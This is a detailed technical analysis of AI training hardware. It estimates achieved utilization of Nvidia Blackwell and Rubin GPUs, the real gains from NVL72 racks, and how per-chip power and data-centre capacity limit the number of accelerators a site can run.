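The times alone do not give Rubin's FLOP/s, but we can estimate it by multiplying the B300's 1.65 PFLOP/s from June by 1.94. This gives 3.2 PFLOP/s, or 18% of Rubin's FP8 peak, assuming that both chips ran mostly in FP8. Utilization would then have fallen from 33% on the B300 to 18% on Rubin, back to about the H100's level.

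The estimate may be too low, because B300 seems to have become faster after June. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave reported 5.54 minutes for the same task on 2,048 B300s, or about 11,300 GPU-minutes. November's result works out to 8,200 GPU-minutes. Part of the difference is because smaller clusters are more efficient. But if software made B300 30% faster, the estimate for Rubin would rise to 4.2 PFLOP/s, or 24% of peak.

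Roofline arithmetic also suggests that Rubin has room to improve. If B300 spends half its time on matrix multiplications, which Rubin does 3.5 times as fast, and half on memory traffic, which Rubin does 2.4 times as fast, the whole step should speed up by a factor of 2.8, but Rubin achieved 1.94. Slower progress in communication accounts for some of the gap, since NVLink bandwidth at most doubled, and immature software probably accounts for some too. Ibarra and colleagues explain that Rubin can run kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation) written for Blackwell, but engineers still have to tune or rewrite them for full speed.

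Results from about a thousand GPUs carry over to somewhat larger clusters. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that Rubin kept about 97% of its speed per GPU when Nvidia went from 256 GPUs to 1,024. Losses were larger in CoreWeave's tests on B300, where going from 2,048 to 8,192 GPUs made training only 2.7 times as fast, cutting the time from 5.54 minutes to 2.02. With 8,192 GPUs, each one handles only about two sequences per update, so it has little work between exchanges with the others. Developers can reduce this loss by using more data per update, as long as the model still learns well from it.

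### Gains from software on unchanged hardware

The B300's speed on DeepSeek-V3 rose from 1.30 to 1.65 PFLOP/s in three months without any change to the chip. Nvidia listed the sources of most of the gain.

| Change | Speedup Nvidia reported |
|---|---|
| Combining small operations, and launching a whole training step at once without the CPU | More than 8% |
| Hiding communication between experts behind other calculations | 8% |
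| Faster selection of experts and regrouping of tokens | 5% |
| Dividing the model's layers more evenly among groups of GPUs | 4% |
| Attention in 8 bits instead of 16 | Not given |

The four listed gains multiply to 1.27, which already equals the whole improvement. The 8-bit attention must have added something too, so the individual figures probably overlap. Unlike the other changes, 8-bit attention moves work into a faster format, which raises the throughput the chip could reach as well as the throughput it achieves.

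Larger speedups usually mean that the original software was slow. Over six months, Nvidia made DeepSeek-V3 training in JAX, Google's programming framework, nearly ten times as fast on the same B300s. It reached 1.03 PFLOP/s, still below what Nvidia's Megatron software had reached in March. A forecast should use the speed of the best available software and ignore the size of the improvement.

Small details can affect throughput as much as a new design. Reflection found that one normalization kernel occupied so many of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors that communication stalled. Replacing the kernel shortened each training step by 10%.

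Developers lose part of these gains when the hardware changes. Engineers had to rewrite Hopper's kernels from scratch for Blackwell, and Ibarra and colleagues expect the same for Feynman, whose architecture is new. Utilization is therefore likely to fall at each major redesign and recover over the following year or two, so B300's recent improvement is unlikely to continue steadily to 2030.

### Clock speed under sustained load

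Peak throughput assumes a fixed clock speed, but a chip throttles, or lowers its clock speed, when it reaches its power or temperature limit. Dense matrix multiplication causes more throttling than most workloads do because it switches more circuits at once.

Direct measurements of Blackwell or Rubin clock speeds during long training runs are scarce, but comparing GB200 with GB300, which has the same BF16 and FP8 peaks, gives a rough limit on how much throttling slows GB200. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* credits GB300's higher power ceiling with letting the GPU "sustain peak performance", which implies that GB200 sometimes could not. In the March tests, B300 was 18% faster on DeepSeek-V3 and 6% faster on Qwen3-235B. Its larger memory explains part of that, since it lets developers recompute less and split the model across fewer GPUs. Throttling therefore probably slows GB200 by no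 more than about 15% relative to B300, and perhaps by much less.

Operators can also choose a lower power limit. The peak of 2.25 PFLOP/s that Reflection used is for a "Max-Q" version of B300 and is 10% below the figure in the rack table. "Max-Q" is Nvidia's usual name for a lower-power setting.

Measured FLOP/s already reflect any throttling that occurred, so a separate deduction for throttling would count the loss twice. The exception is a benchmark that runs for only a few minutes, which may miss the effects of hot weather or a strained cooling system.

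### A range for each format

The ranges below are fractions of the peak throughput calculated earlier for each mix of number formats. They apply to large pretraining runs, mostly of mixture-of-experts models, and exclude time lost to failures.

| GPU and format | Peak, PFLOP/s | Low | Central | High | Central throughput, PFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, 85% FP8 | 4.3 | 20% | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
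| Rubin, all BF16 | 4 | 20% | 30% | 45% | 1.2 |
| Rubin, 85% FP8 | 11.6 | 15% | 25% | 40% | 2.9 |
| Rubin, 85% NVFP4 | 16.2 | 12% | 22% | 35% | 3.6 |

For BF16, Beam supports the low value and Llama 3.1 the high one, with a small allowance for Rubin's better ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic. For Rubin in FP8, the MLPerf-based estimate of 3.2 PFLOP/s is 28% of the mixed peak. The central value is slightly lower because real runs are slower than benchmarks, though better software should partly offset this. The high value assumes that software improvements eventually let Rubin reach the 38% that B300 achieves now.

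The low FP8 value of about 15% is roughly half of Rubin's 28%, to account for the gap between benchmarks and real training. If matrix multiplications take half of B300's time in FP8, the benchmark software would achieve about 1.1 PFLOP/s in BF16, or 44% of the peak. Beam reached less than half of that in real training.

The NVFP4 range is the least certain because developers have published little about utilization in that format. In MLPerf's November 2025 round, the first with NVFP4 training entries, Nvidia trained Llama 3.1 405B to the benchmark's target in 10 minutes on 5,120 Blackwell GPUs, but the training time alone doesn't give utilization. The range here is therefore based on the FP8 estimate. If matrix multiplications take half the time on Rubin, making them twice as fast raises overall throughput by at most a third. NVFP4's extra scaling and rounding reduce that gain to perhaps a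 quarter, which gives 3.6 PFLOP/s. The 13% allowance for lost quality lowers this to 3.2 PFLOP/s, only about a tenth more than FP8 provides.

With these central values, Rubin is 2.2 times as fast as Blackwell in FP8 training, compared with 3.5 times at peak throughput. Both packages have two compute dies, so the speedup per die is also 2.2 times. Rubin needs a third more CoWoS wafers for the same number of packages, so the speedup per wafer is about 1.7 times.

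## Counting what rack-scale systems add

The speed tests behind the Blackwell and Rubin estimates ran in NVL72 racks, so the utilization figures already include whatever the rack contributes. Multiplying by the large gains Nvidia advertises for the rack itself would count that contribution twice.

### Inside an NVL72 rack

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 has 18 compute trays with four GPUs each and nine NVLink switch trays. About 5,000 copper cables at the back of the rack connect the trays, and any GPU can reach any other through a single switch. In the older design, which Nvidia still sells, NVLink joins only the eight GPUs of one server.

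A GPU reads and writes another GPU's memory directly over NVLink. Traffic to other racks goes through a slower InfiniBand or Ethernet network. The table gives the bandwidth per GPU in one direction.

| System | GPUs in the NVLink domain | NVLink, GB/s | Network, GB/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 450 | 50 | 9 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 900 | 100 | 9 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1,500 | 200 | 7.5 |

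In H100 clusters, NVLink was already nine times as fast as the network between servers. The rack's main change is that NVLink now connects each GPU to 71 others instead of seven.

A rack adds no peak FLOP/s beyond the sum of its 72 GPUs' individual peaks. The GPU in GB200 has a BF16 peak of 2.5 PFLOP/s, compared with 2.25 for a standalone B200, but SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* attributes the difference to liquid cooling, which lets the chip use more power. The specification table already includes this higher peak. Otherwise, a rack can only raise utilization or make it practical to train models that would run badly on smaller domains.

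### Which traffic fits inside the domain

Developers divide a training run among GPUs in four main ways, and each produces different traffic. The example here uses the layer shape of Kimi K2.7 Code, an open mixture-of-experts model that *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used in its benchmarks. Each layer has 384 experts and sends each token, represented by a list of 7,168 numbers, to eight of them. Sixty such layers hold about a trillion weights. Suppose each GPU handles 4,096 tokens at a time and stores each number in two bytes. One copy of its tokens then takes 59 MB.

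Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication across GPUs. Each GPU calculates part of the result, and the GPUs then add up their parts, usually twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. The next calculation has to wait for the sum, so this traffic needs the fastest links. But tensor parallelism rarely needs 72 GPUs. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) split each layer of GPT-3 over four H100s even though the server had eight. An eight-way split would have cut a matrix dimension of 12,288 to 1,536 per GPU, and a 72-way split would cut it to about 171. Tensor Cores are less efficient on smaller matrices.

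Expert parallelism places different experts on different GPUs. In every mixture-of-experts layer, each GPU sends its tokens to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts and then collects the results. The backward pass repeats both exchanges. This traffic benefits more than any other from a larger domain.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a different group of consecutive layers. A GPU passes on its 59 MB only after the last layer in its group, and the transfer takes about 0.6 milliseconds over the GB300's network. The main drawback is that later GPUs sit idle until the first tokens reach them.

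In data parallelism, each group of GPUs trains its own copy of the model on different text, and the groups combine their gradients once per update. If each copy of the example model is split across 72 GPUs, each GPU holds 14 billion weights, and sending the gradients for those weights over the network takes about 0.3 seconds. At the speed Nvidia reported in June, one update in the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark would take about ten seconds on 1,024 B300s, which leaves time for software to send the gradients while the GPUs do other work. Nvidia's speed per GPU on that model with 1,024 GPUs was 98.5% of its speed with 256.

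| Method | What the GPUs exchange | How often | Usual link on NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial results | Several times per layer | NVLink |
| Expert | Tokens and expert outputs | Twice per layer in each pass | NVLink |
| Pipeline | Output of a group of layers | Once per group in each pass | NVLink or network |
| Data | Gradients | Once per update | Network |

### Expert traffic with 8 and with 72 GPUs

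*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* gives a formula for the amount each GPU sends in one exchange:

**numbers sent = T × K × h × (G − 1) / G**

T is the number of tokens on the GPU, K is the number of experts per token, h is the number of values per token, and G is the number of GPUs that share the experts. The last factor removes tokens whose expert is on the same GPU. In the example, 4,096 × 8 × 7,168 is 235 million values, or 470 MB. The table divides this traffic between the B300's two kinds of link.

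| Arrangement | Over NVLink | Over the network | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs in one server | 411 MB | 0 | 0.5 ms |
| 72 GPUs in nine servers | 46 MB | 418 MB | 4.2 ms |
| 72 GPUs in one rack | 463 MB | 0 | 0.5 ms |

The two exchanges in a forward pass together take at least 8.4 milliseconds across nine servers and 1.0 in the rack. Sul and colleagues spread the experts of such a layer over 64 GPUs and measured 2.5 milliseconds for the whole forward pass, including communication. Across servers, the exchanges alone would take more than three times as long. Software can send a token only once to a server that holds several of its experts. This would save about 30% if tokens chose experts at random, but the exchanges would still take more than twice as long as the whole layer does in the rack.

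Keeping the experts on eight GPUs avoids the network, but it fills most of each GPU's memory and gives each expert few tokens. Each GPU would have to hold 127 billion weights, or 254 GB of the B300's 288 GB, before storing any gradients. With 72 GPUs, the weights take 28 GB per GPU. Pipeline parallelism can also save memory, but each expert would still receive few tokens. Each expert receives an average of 683 tokens with eight GPUs and 6,144 with 72. For the first matrices in each expert, this gives about 900 FP8 operations per byte with eight GPUs and about 2,100 with 72. Rubin needs 910 operations per byte to reach its FP8 peak, so the smaller group would fall just short.

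### What the rack adds in practice

The cleanest measurement comes from *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. During reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from scored answers, Nvidia's software could split GPUs that shared experts across different GB200 racks without anyone noticing, which sent their traffic over InfiniBand. Grouping the GPUs by rack raised overall throughput by 20% on the same chips. The gain in pretraining could differ, because reinforcement learning also spends time generating text.

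Models without experts seem to gain much less. Lambda, a cloud company, reports in *MLPerf Training v5.1* that its GB300 rack fine-tuned Llama 2 70B 1.6 times as fast as the best system of 64 B200s and 1.27 times as fast as the best GB200 rack. The GB200 rack was therefore about 1.26 times as fast as the B200 system. If it used all 72 GPUs, having more chips accounts for a factor of 1.125 and their higher peak throughput for a factor of 1.11, which leaves about 1% for everything else. That 1% is rough because the systems and possibly the software differed, but it gives no sign that the rack itself adds much speed.

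A bigger domain also needs suitable software. Sul and colleagues found that a simple baseline beat specialised expert-parallel software, most of it designed for slower networks, in nearly half of their tests. The CPUs in GB300 racks also took 1.5 to 3 times as long to launch common operations as those in eight-GPU servers. The researchers wrote a single GPU program that handles a layer's calculation and communication together and rarely has to wait for the CPU. On 512 B300s, it raised training throughput by 41%, from 761 to 1,070 tokens per second per GPU.

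### GB200 against H100

At launch, Nvidia promised that GB200 racks would train large language models four times as fast as H100 systems, although the FP8 peak per GPU had risen only 2.5-fold. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 NVL72. The copper connections remained unreliable even after long testing, and operators lacked good tools for finding faults. The rack also cost about 1.6 times as much per GPU to own and run as an H100 system, so each GPU had to train at least 1.6 times as fast for the rack to be worth buying for training.

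| Comparison | GB200 speed per GPU relative to H100 |
|---|---|
| FP8 peak | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, early GB200 result | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B in MLPerf, 512 GPUs | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2026 | 2.8 |

The early DeepSeek-V3 result on GB200, 0.61 PFLOP/s per GPU, would barely have covered the extra cost. By March 2026, GB200 had reached 1.05 PFLOP/s on the same model. Nvidia now describes the 2.7-fold gain from 0.61 on GB200 to 1.65 on B300 as coming from "a single generation", but a factor of 1.7 came from improvement on GB200 itself.

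In Nvidia's results, GB200's 2.2-fold speedup over the H100 on Llama 3.1 405B, which has no experts, is smaller than the rise in peak throughput. On DeepSeek-V3, the 2.8-fold speedup is about 13% larger than that rise. The rack probably explains part of this, but GB200 also has more than twice the H100's memory, and the H100 test used 1,024 GPUs while the GB200 test used 256.

Later speedups partly reflect a change of number format. Nvidia reports that GB300 was 4.2 times as fast as Hopper at training Llama 3.1 405B, and credits much of the latest gain to higher FP4 throughput and larger memory. Using rental prices and later benchmark results, Nvidia calculates that GB200 gives almost twice the H100's training performance per dollar.

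Reliability has improved enough for much larger jobs. In June 2026, Nvidia listed benchmark results on 8,192 GPUs for both GB200 and GB300. Sul and colleagues report that Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, uses their software to train its own model across tens of thousands of GPUs. For Rubin, Nvidia has removed the cables inside the compute trays, and operators can replace a switch tray while the rack is running. Measuring how much downtime these changes prevent will require long training runs.

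### Why inference gains do not carry over

The largest gains claimed for the rack are in inference. Nvidia reports that CoreWeave generated ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt on Vera Rubin as on a Grace Blackwell rack. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports a gain of up to 30 times over GB300 on another model, but these are early results that SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed.

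A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so each step requires little arithmetic relative to the data the GPU reads. When users need fast answers, spreading the model's weights over 72 GPUs helps because each GPU reads a smaller share. Training processes thousands of tokens together, so it reuses each weight much more and gains less from spreading them out. Nvidia also claims a tenfold inference gain for eight-GPU servers, but it compares Rubin's sparse NVFP4 results with the B200's dense ones. Forecasts of training compute should therefore exclude these inference gains.

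### Can Rubin train with a quarter of the GPUs?

Nvidia's main training claim is a projection for training a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in one month. Aubrey, a marketing director at Nvidia, says this would take 64,000 GPUs in Blackwell racks or 16,000 in Rubin racks. Each Rubin GPU would therefore do four times the work of a Blackwell GPU. Dense NVFP4 throughput rises by a factor of 3.5, from 10 to 35 PFLOP/s per GPU, so utilization would also have to rise by a factor of 4 / 3.5, or about 1.14.

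The rack cannot explain the whole fourfold gain, since both systems have 72 GPUs in a domain. Nvidia makes the same projection for eight-GPU servers, where it says Rubin can match the B200 with a quarter of the GPUs. The peak rises 3.9-fold in that comparison, from 9 to 35 PFLOP/s, so almost none of the gain would have to come from better utilization.

A rise in utilization would be surprising, because NVLink bandwidth grows only 1.7-fold and memory bandwidth 2.4-fold. Sul and colleagues expect communication to limit Rubin more than it limits Blackwell. Aubrey's article also used bandwidth figures for Rubin that Nvidia has since lowered. Nvidia still projects that Rubin will need a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell.

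The factor of 1.14 also assumes that every operation runs in NVFP4. If 15% stay in BF16 on both chips, Rubin's advantage falls to a factor of 2.3, and utilization would have to rise by a factor of 1.7 to meet the projection. Nvidia does not state which formats it used. If it assumed mostly FP8 for Blackwell and mostly NVFP4 for Rubin, with the same 15% in BF16, Rubin's advantage would be a factor of 3.7 and the projection would be easier to reach.

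Benchmarks so far show a smaller gain than projected. Rubin trained DeepSeek-V3 1.94 times as fast as B300, which had been 18% faster than GB200 in March. Multiplying these gains puts Rubin at about 2.3 times GB200's speed, so a job that needs 64,000 GB200 GPUs would need about 28,000 Rubins. A much larger model might benefit more from Rubin, and Rubin's software will improve, but its speed advantage over GB200 would have to grow by a further factor of 1.7 to reach the projection.

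The GPU count also depends on how many parameters the model activates for each token, which Nvidia does not give. At the central estimate of 3.6 PFLOP/s for NVFP4 training, 16,000 Rubins perform 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. Dividing by 6 × 100 trillion tokens gives about 250 billion active parameters, or 2.5% of the model. If the model activated 5.5%, as DeepSeek-V3 does, each Rubin would have to sustain 8 PFLOP/s, well above even the high estimate of 5.7. The projection is therefore best treated as an upper bound on Rubin's advantage over GB200.

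### Larger domains and the rule for the forecast

Nvidia plans domains of 144 GPUs in the Kyber rack, whose timing is disputed, and domains of 576 and 1,152 GPUs that span several racks. Patel and colleagues expect copper links to remain within racks and optical links to connect the racks in the two largest systems. These domains will probably add less to training than the step from 8 to 72 GPUs did. That step moved about 90% of the example's expert traffic from the network to NVLink. A domain of 144 helps expert parallelism only if developers spread the experts over more than 72 GPUs. With 384 experts, each of 144 GPUs would hold fewer than three per layer. The larger domains could help more with models that have many more experts.

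A forecast should count rack gains once, as part of utilization. The central estimate of 2.9 PFLOP/s for Rubin in FP8 already comes from tests on racks, so adding the 20% from *Nemotron 3 Ultra* would count the gain twice and raise the estimate to 3.5 PFLOP/s. Multiplying Nvidia's projected fourfold gain by the 3.5-fold rise in peak throughput would be a much larger error, giving a 14-fold gain. A separate adjustment makes sense only when the utilization figure comes from eight-GPU servers and the forecast is for racks. In that case, 10 to 20% is reasonable for mixture-of-experts models. Downtime from faulty racks reduces time in service, so it should not also lower the utilization figure.

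## Checking the forecast against power

TSMC may be able to make more accelerators than data centers can run. Each new generation of package draws more electricity than the last, and an operator already using all the power from its grid connection can add chips only by switching others off. A forecast based on wafers therefore also needs to estimate how many accelerators the available gigawatts can run, and to use the lower of the two estimates as the supply.

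### Rated power per package

A package's rated power is the most it may draw in sustained use. The table divides it by the area of the compute dies.

| GPU | Rated power | Compute silicon | Watts per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 814 mm² | 0.86 |
| B200 in ordinary servers | 1,000 W | 1,600 mm² | 0.63 |
| Blackwell in GB200 | 1,200 W | 1,600 mm² | 0.75 |
| B300 in GB300 | 1,400 W | 1,600 mm² | 0.88 |
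| Rubin, Max-Q setting | 1,800 W | 1,600 mm² | 1.13 |
| Rubin, Max-P setting | 2,300 W | 1,600 mm² | 1.44 |

Most of the Hopper and Blackwell ratings come from Nvidia, but the lower B200 rating comes from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's full-spec Blackwell B200 AI GPU uses 1200W of power*.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* relayed an analyst's report that Nvidia had raised Rubin's power rating from 1,800 W to 2,300 W to stay ahead of AMD. Chu and colleagues explain that both ratings apply to the same chip. The 2,300 W setting, Max-P, gives the highest speed, and the 1,800 W setting, Max-Q, gives the best speed per watt. Users can choose either setting in software, or any other limit up to 2,300 W.

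Power per package rises 3.3-fold from the H100 to Rubin at Max-P. Doubling the silicon area accounts for a factor of 2.0, and higher power per square millimetre accounts for the remaining factor of 1.7. Blackwell doubled the area but ran at lower power density than the H100. Rubin kept the same area as Blackwell and nearly doubled the power density of GB200. The power ratings also include memory and chiplets, so the last column somewhat overstates the power of the compute dies.

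Unconfirmed reports give Rubin Ultra power ratings of 1,200 W, 1,800 W and 2,600 to 2,800 W, presumably for different versions. The design was still changing in mid-2026. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) described its memory as undecided, and James reported a cut from four compute dies to two. The highest rating would mean 1.6 to 1.75 watts per square millimetre with two dies, again more than Rubin, but only 0.8 to 0.9 with four.

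### Liquid cooling and the 600 kW rack

Air cannot carry away this much heat from such a small space. In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant flows through metal plates pressed against the chips, and the heat it absorbs equals the flow multiplied by the coolant's heat capacity and its rise in temperature. Nvidia rates the Vera Rubin rack at a maximum of 227 kW. If water enters at 45°C and leaves at 65°C, the rack needs about 2.7 litres per second. Chu and colleagues report that liquid removes all the heat from Rubin's compute trays, compared with 85% in GB200 and GB300, where fans remove the rest.

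Warm coolant saves electricity because outside air can often cool it again without chillers, depending on the climate. Nvidia says a site in Ireland may need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year. Blackwell can already be cooled with water above 40°C, but according to Chu and colleagues most operators still design for 20 to 30°C.

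Getting electricity into the rack is also difficult. The rack runs internally at 50 volts, so 227 kW requires a current of about 4,500 amperes. The heat lost in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so Rubin's main copper bar needs its own liquid cooling.

The Kyber rack would make this much harder. Huang announced that Kyber would draw 600 kW, according to DatacenterDynamics. Delivering that power would take 12,000 amperes at 50 volts but 750 at 800 volts. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026) forecasts that adoption of 800-volt equipment will pick up after Rubin Ultra launches in the second half of 2027 and become widespread in 2028.

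Huang announced the 600 kW figure for a rack of 144 packages with four dies each. If each Rubin Ultra package has two dies and draws 2,600 to 2,800 W, and the rest of the rack uses the same share of power as in Vera Rubin, the rack would need about 510 to 550 kW, nearly all of the announced power for half as many dies.

### From chip power to all-in power

A data center needs much more power than its GPUs draw. Epoch AI breaks down the difference for GB200 systems:

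- CPUs, switches and other parts of the rack multiply GPU power by 1.53.
- Networking between racks and management computers multiply the result by 1.14.
- Cooling and electrical losses multiply it by a further 1.4 at peak demand.

With all overheads included, the site draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs alone, so GPUs account for about 40% of the total. On this basis, each GPU in a GB200 needs about 2.9 kW. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated 1.7 kW for the H100.

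The last factor is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total power to the power of its computing equipment. It varies a lot. Nvidia assumes 1.1 in its planning example for Rubin, which suits an efficient site with warm-water cooling. At full power, a rack draws 227 kW, or 3.15 kW for each of its 72 Rubins. Adding 14% for networking and applying a PUE of 1.1 brings the total to about 4.0 kW per Rubin. With Epoch AI's PUE of 1.4, it would be 5.0 kW.

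### How Nvidia fits 40,000 Rubins into 100 MW

Nvidia's specification table has a column for a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kW per GPU. A single package can draw 2.3 kW, which would leave only 0.2 kW per GPU for CPUs, networking and cooling.

The design depends on MaxLPS (Maximum Land Power Shell). Operators normally reserve enough electricity for every rack to reach its maximum at once, though few racks do. MaxLPS includes software that reads the power use of GPUs and racks every few seconds, lowers the limits on those using less than their share, and raises the limits on others. The operator can then install more racks on the same connection. Nvidia also includes savings from warm-water cooling and from tuning each GPU for its workload.

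Nvidia says this allows up to 40% more GPUs, which seems to explain the 40,000. A 100 MW site with a PUE of 1.1 has 91 MW for equipment, enough for 400 racks at 227 kW each, or 28,800 GPUs. Adding 40% gives about 40,300.

The evidence for the 40% comes from inference workloads. In tests Nvidia describes, MaxLPS cut the power reserved for a Vera Rubin rack running DeepSeek-R1 from 136 kW to 101 kW without lowering throughput. Nvidia calls its figure of 400 GPUs per megawatt an illustrative inference scenario and says Rubin testing is still in progress. Nvidia's *Inference power pilot*, a guide for operators, advises treating 40% more compute only as a starting point for experiments.

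Training leaves less unused power to share than inference does, because the GPUs in a training run work in step and many of them reach their maximum together, while inference servers are busy at different times. Nvidia therefore tells operators that a site that starts with training may have to leave some rack positions empty. Part of the saving still applies to training. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia found that smoothing out sudden changes in demand reduced a Vera Rubin rack's peak power by 13% during language model training.

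The specification table lists 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in BF16 and 7 × 10²⁰ in FP8 for the site, which is 40,000 times the peak of one GPU. The GPUs could not all reach that peak at once if each needed its maximum power to do so. In Nvidia's breakdown of a 100 MW site, 60 MW remains for AI work after cooling, electrical losses and downtime. That is 1.5 kW per GPU, including its share of the CPUs and switches, or about half of the 3.15 kW needed at full power.

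A chip running at half power keeps more than half its speed. Each time a circuit switches, it uses energy proportional to the square of its voltage, and a slower circuit can run at a lower voltage. If voltage fell in proportion to clock speed, power would fall with the cube of clock speed, and a chip at half power would keep 79% of its speed. Real chips save less power than this when they slow down. The B200 in ordinary servers has 90% of the throughput of the GB200 version at 83% of the power, and extending that relationship to half power gives 67% of the throughput. The 40,000 Rubins would therefore deliver roughly 67 to 79% of the listed total if they all ran dense arithmetic at the same time.

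For training, 3.3 kW is a better central estimate of Rubin's all-in power. According to Chu and colleagues, the rack draws 20% more power at Max-P than at Max-Q. At Max-Q it therefore draws about 189 kW, or 3.3 kW per GPU once networking and a PUE of 1.1 are included. Full power with the 13% smoothing gives almost the same figure, 3.4 kW. A reasonable range is 2.5 to 4.0 kW, or higher at sites with less efficient cooling.

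### FLOP/s per watt by generation

The next table divides each chip's peak dense throughput by its package's rated power, excluding power used by the rest of the data center. The figure for Rubin at Max-Q is based on an assumed 90% of peak throughput. Chu and colleagues say that Max-P's speed gain over Max-Q is well short of its 20% increase in rack power, which implies that Max-Q keeps more than 83% of Max-P's speed.

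| GPU | BF16, trillion FLOP/s per watt | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 | 2.8 | None |
| Blackwell in GB200 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| B300 in GB300 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Rubin at 2,300 W | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |
| Rubin at 1,800 W | 2.0 | 8.8 | 17.5 |

In BF16, Rubin is no more efficient than the Blackwell GPU in GB200. Its throughput is 1.6 times as high, but its rated power is 1.5 times as high at Max-Q and 1.9 times as high at Max-P. This comparison may slightly understate Rubin's efficiency, since the chip may not need its full rated power for BF16 work.

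Epoch AI's 2024 forecast used a 28% annual improvement in peak FLOP/s per watt, measured on machine learning GPUs from 2010 to 2024. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) tracked only the leading GPUs and TPUs, in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a 2026 overview, also gives roughly 40%. The table below compares these trends with the four years from the H100 to Rubin.

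| H100 to Rubin at 2,300 W | Total gain per watt | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 on both | 1.2 | 5% |
| FP8 on both | 2.7 | 28% |
| BF16 to FP8, or FP8 to NVFP4 | 5.4 | 52% |

FP8 progress matches the slower trend exactly, while BF16 has fallen far behind both trends. Extending the 40% trend to 2030 would be much too optimistic for BF16 training. For FP8, something near 30% a year is more plausible. Gains of 50% a year require moving to a smaller number format every generation or two, and there is little room to shrink formats below 4 bits.

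Epoch AI's 2024 forecast assumed that a 2030 training run would get four times the computation per watt from better hardware and a further doubling from replacing BF16 with FP8, for an eightfold gain in total. On paper, Rubin already provides a 5.4-fold gain.

### What one gigawatt can run

If an H100 needs 1.4 kW all-in, a 1 GW site can run 714,000 of them. It can run 400,000 Rubins at Nvidia's figure of 2.5 kW each. The table adds the higher power estimates.

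| GPU | All-in power | GPUs in 1 GW | BF16, 10²¹ FLOP/s | FP8, 10²¹ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, assumed | 1.4 kW | 714,000 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| H100, Epoch AI | 1.7 kW | 588,000 | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Rubin, MaxLPS at listed peak | 2.5 kW | 400,000 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Rubin at 1,800 W | 3.3 kW | 303,000 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Rubin at 2,300 W | 4.0 kW | 250,000 | 1.0 | 4.4 |

At 1.4 kW per H100 and 2.5 kW per Rubin, replacing H100s with Rubins raises the site's BF16 throughput 2.3-fold and its FP8 throughput 5-fold. These gains are smaller than the 4-fold and 8.8-fold gains per package because the site can power only 56% as many Rubins as H100s.

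Those figures are favorable to both chips. With Epoch AI's figures of 1.7 kW for the H100 and 3.3 kW for Rubin, the gains are 1.9-fold and 4.1-fold. Part of these gains still comes from assuming better cooling for Rubin, and with a PUE of 1.4 they would shrink to about 1.5-fold and 3.2-fold.

### Do chips or power run out first?

To find out whether chip production or power is the tighter limit, a forecaster can multiply the number of packages made in a year by the all-in power of each and compare the result with the power capacity that data centers add. Epoch AI used a similar method, multiplying rated power by 2.5, and estimated that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they all ran at full power at once.

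Morgan Stanley's forecast of 5.4 million Nvidia chips for 2026 implies about 16 GW of power demand, at an average of 3 kW per chip. Nvidia was expected to use about 60% of packaging capacity. If other designers' chips need as much power per packaging wafer, the year's chips would need about 27 GW in total, almost as much as all earlier chips combined.

Estimates of the power being added are harder to use because many start from the number of chips. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites research by the American policy institute RAND, which found that AI data centers might need 68 GW by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030. These figures assume that chip supply keeps growing exponentially, so they cannot be used to check whether enough electricity will be available.

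In a report covered by Modern Power Systems, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that AI power capacity in the United States was about 5 GW and could exceed 50 GW by 2030. That would be an average increase of about 9 GW a year, a third of what the 2026 chips need, so the rest of the world would have to supply the other 18 GW. The 5 GW figure looks low beside Epoch AI's worldwide figure of 30 GW, and some of the chips sold may not have been running yet, so the growth rate is probably more informative than the level.

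A tenfold increase in about five years means growth of 58% a year. The computing power of AI chips sold has recently grown faster, at 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency improves by 28 to 40% a year, sustaining 2.5-fold growth would require power to grow 1.8- to 2-fold a year. Starting from 30 GW at the end of 2025, AI would need roughly 550 to 850 GW by the end of 2030. All US power plants together had a capacity of about 1,200 GW in 2024.

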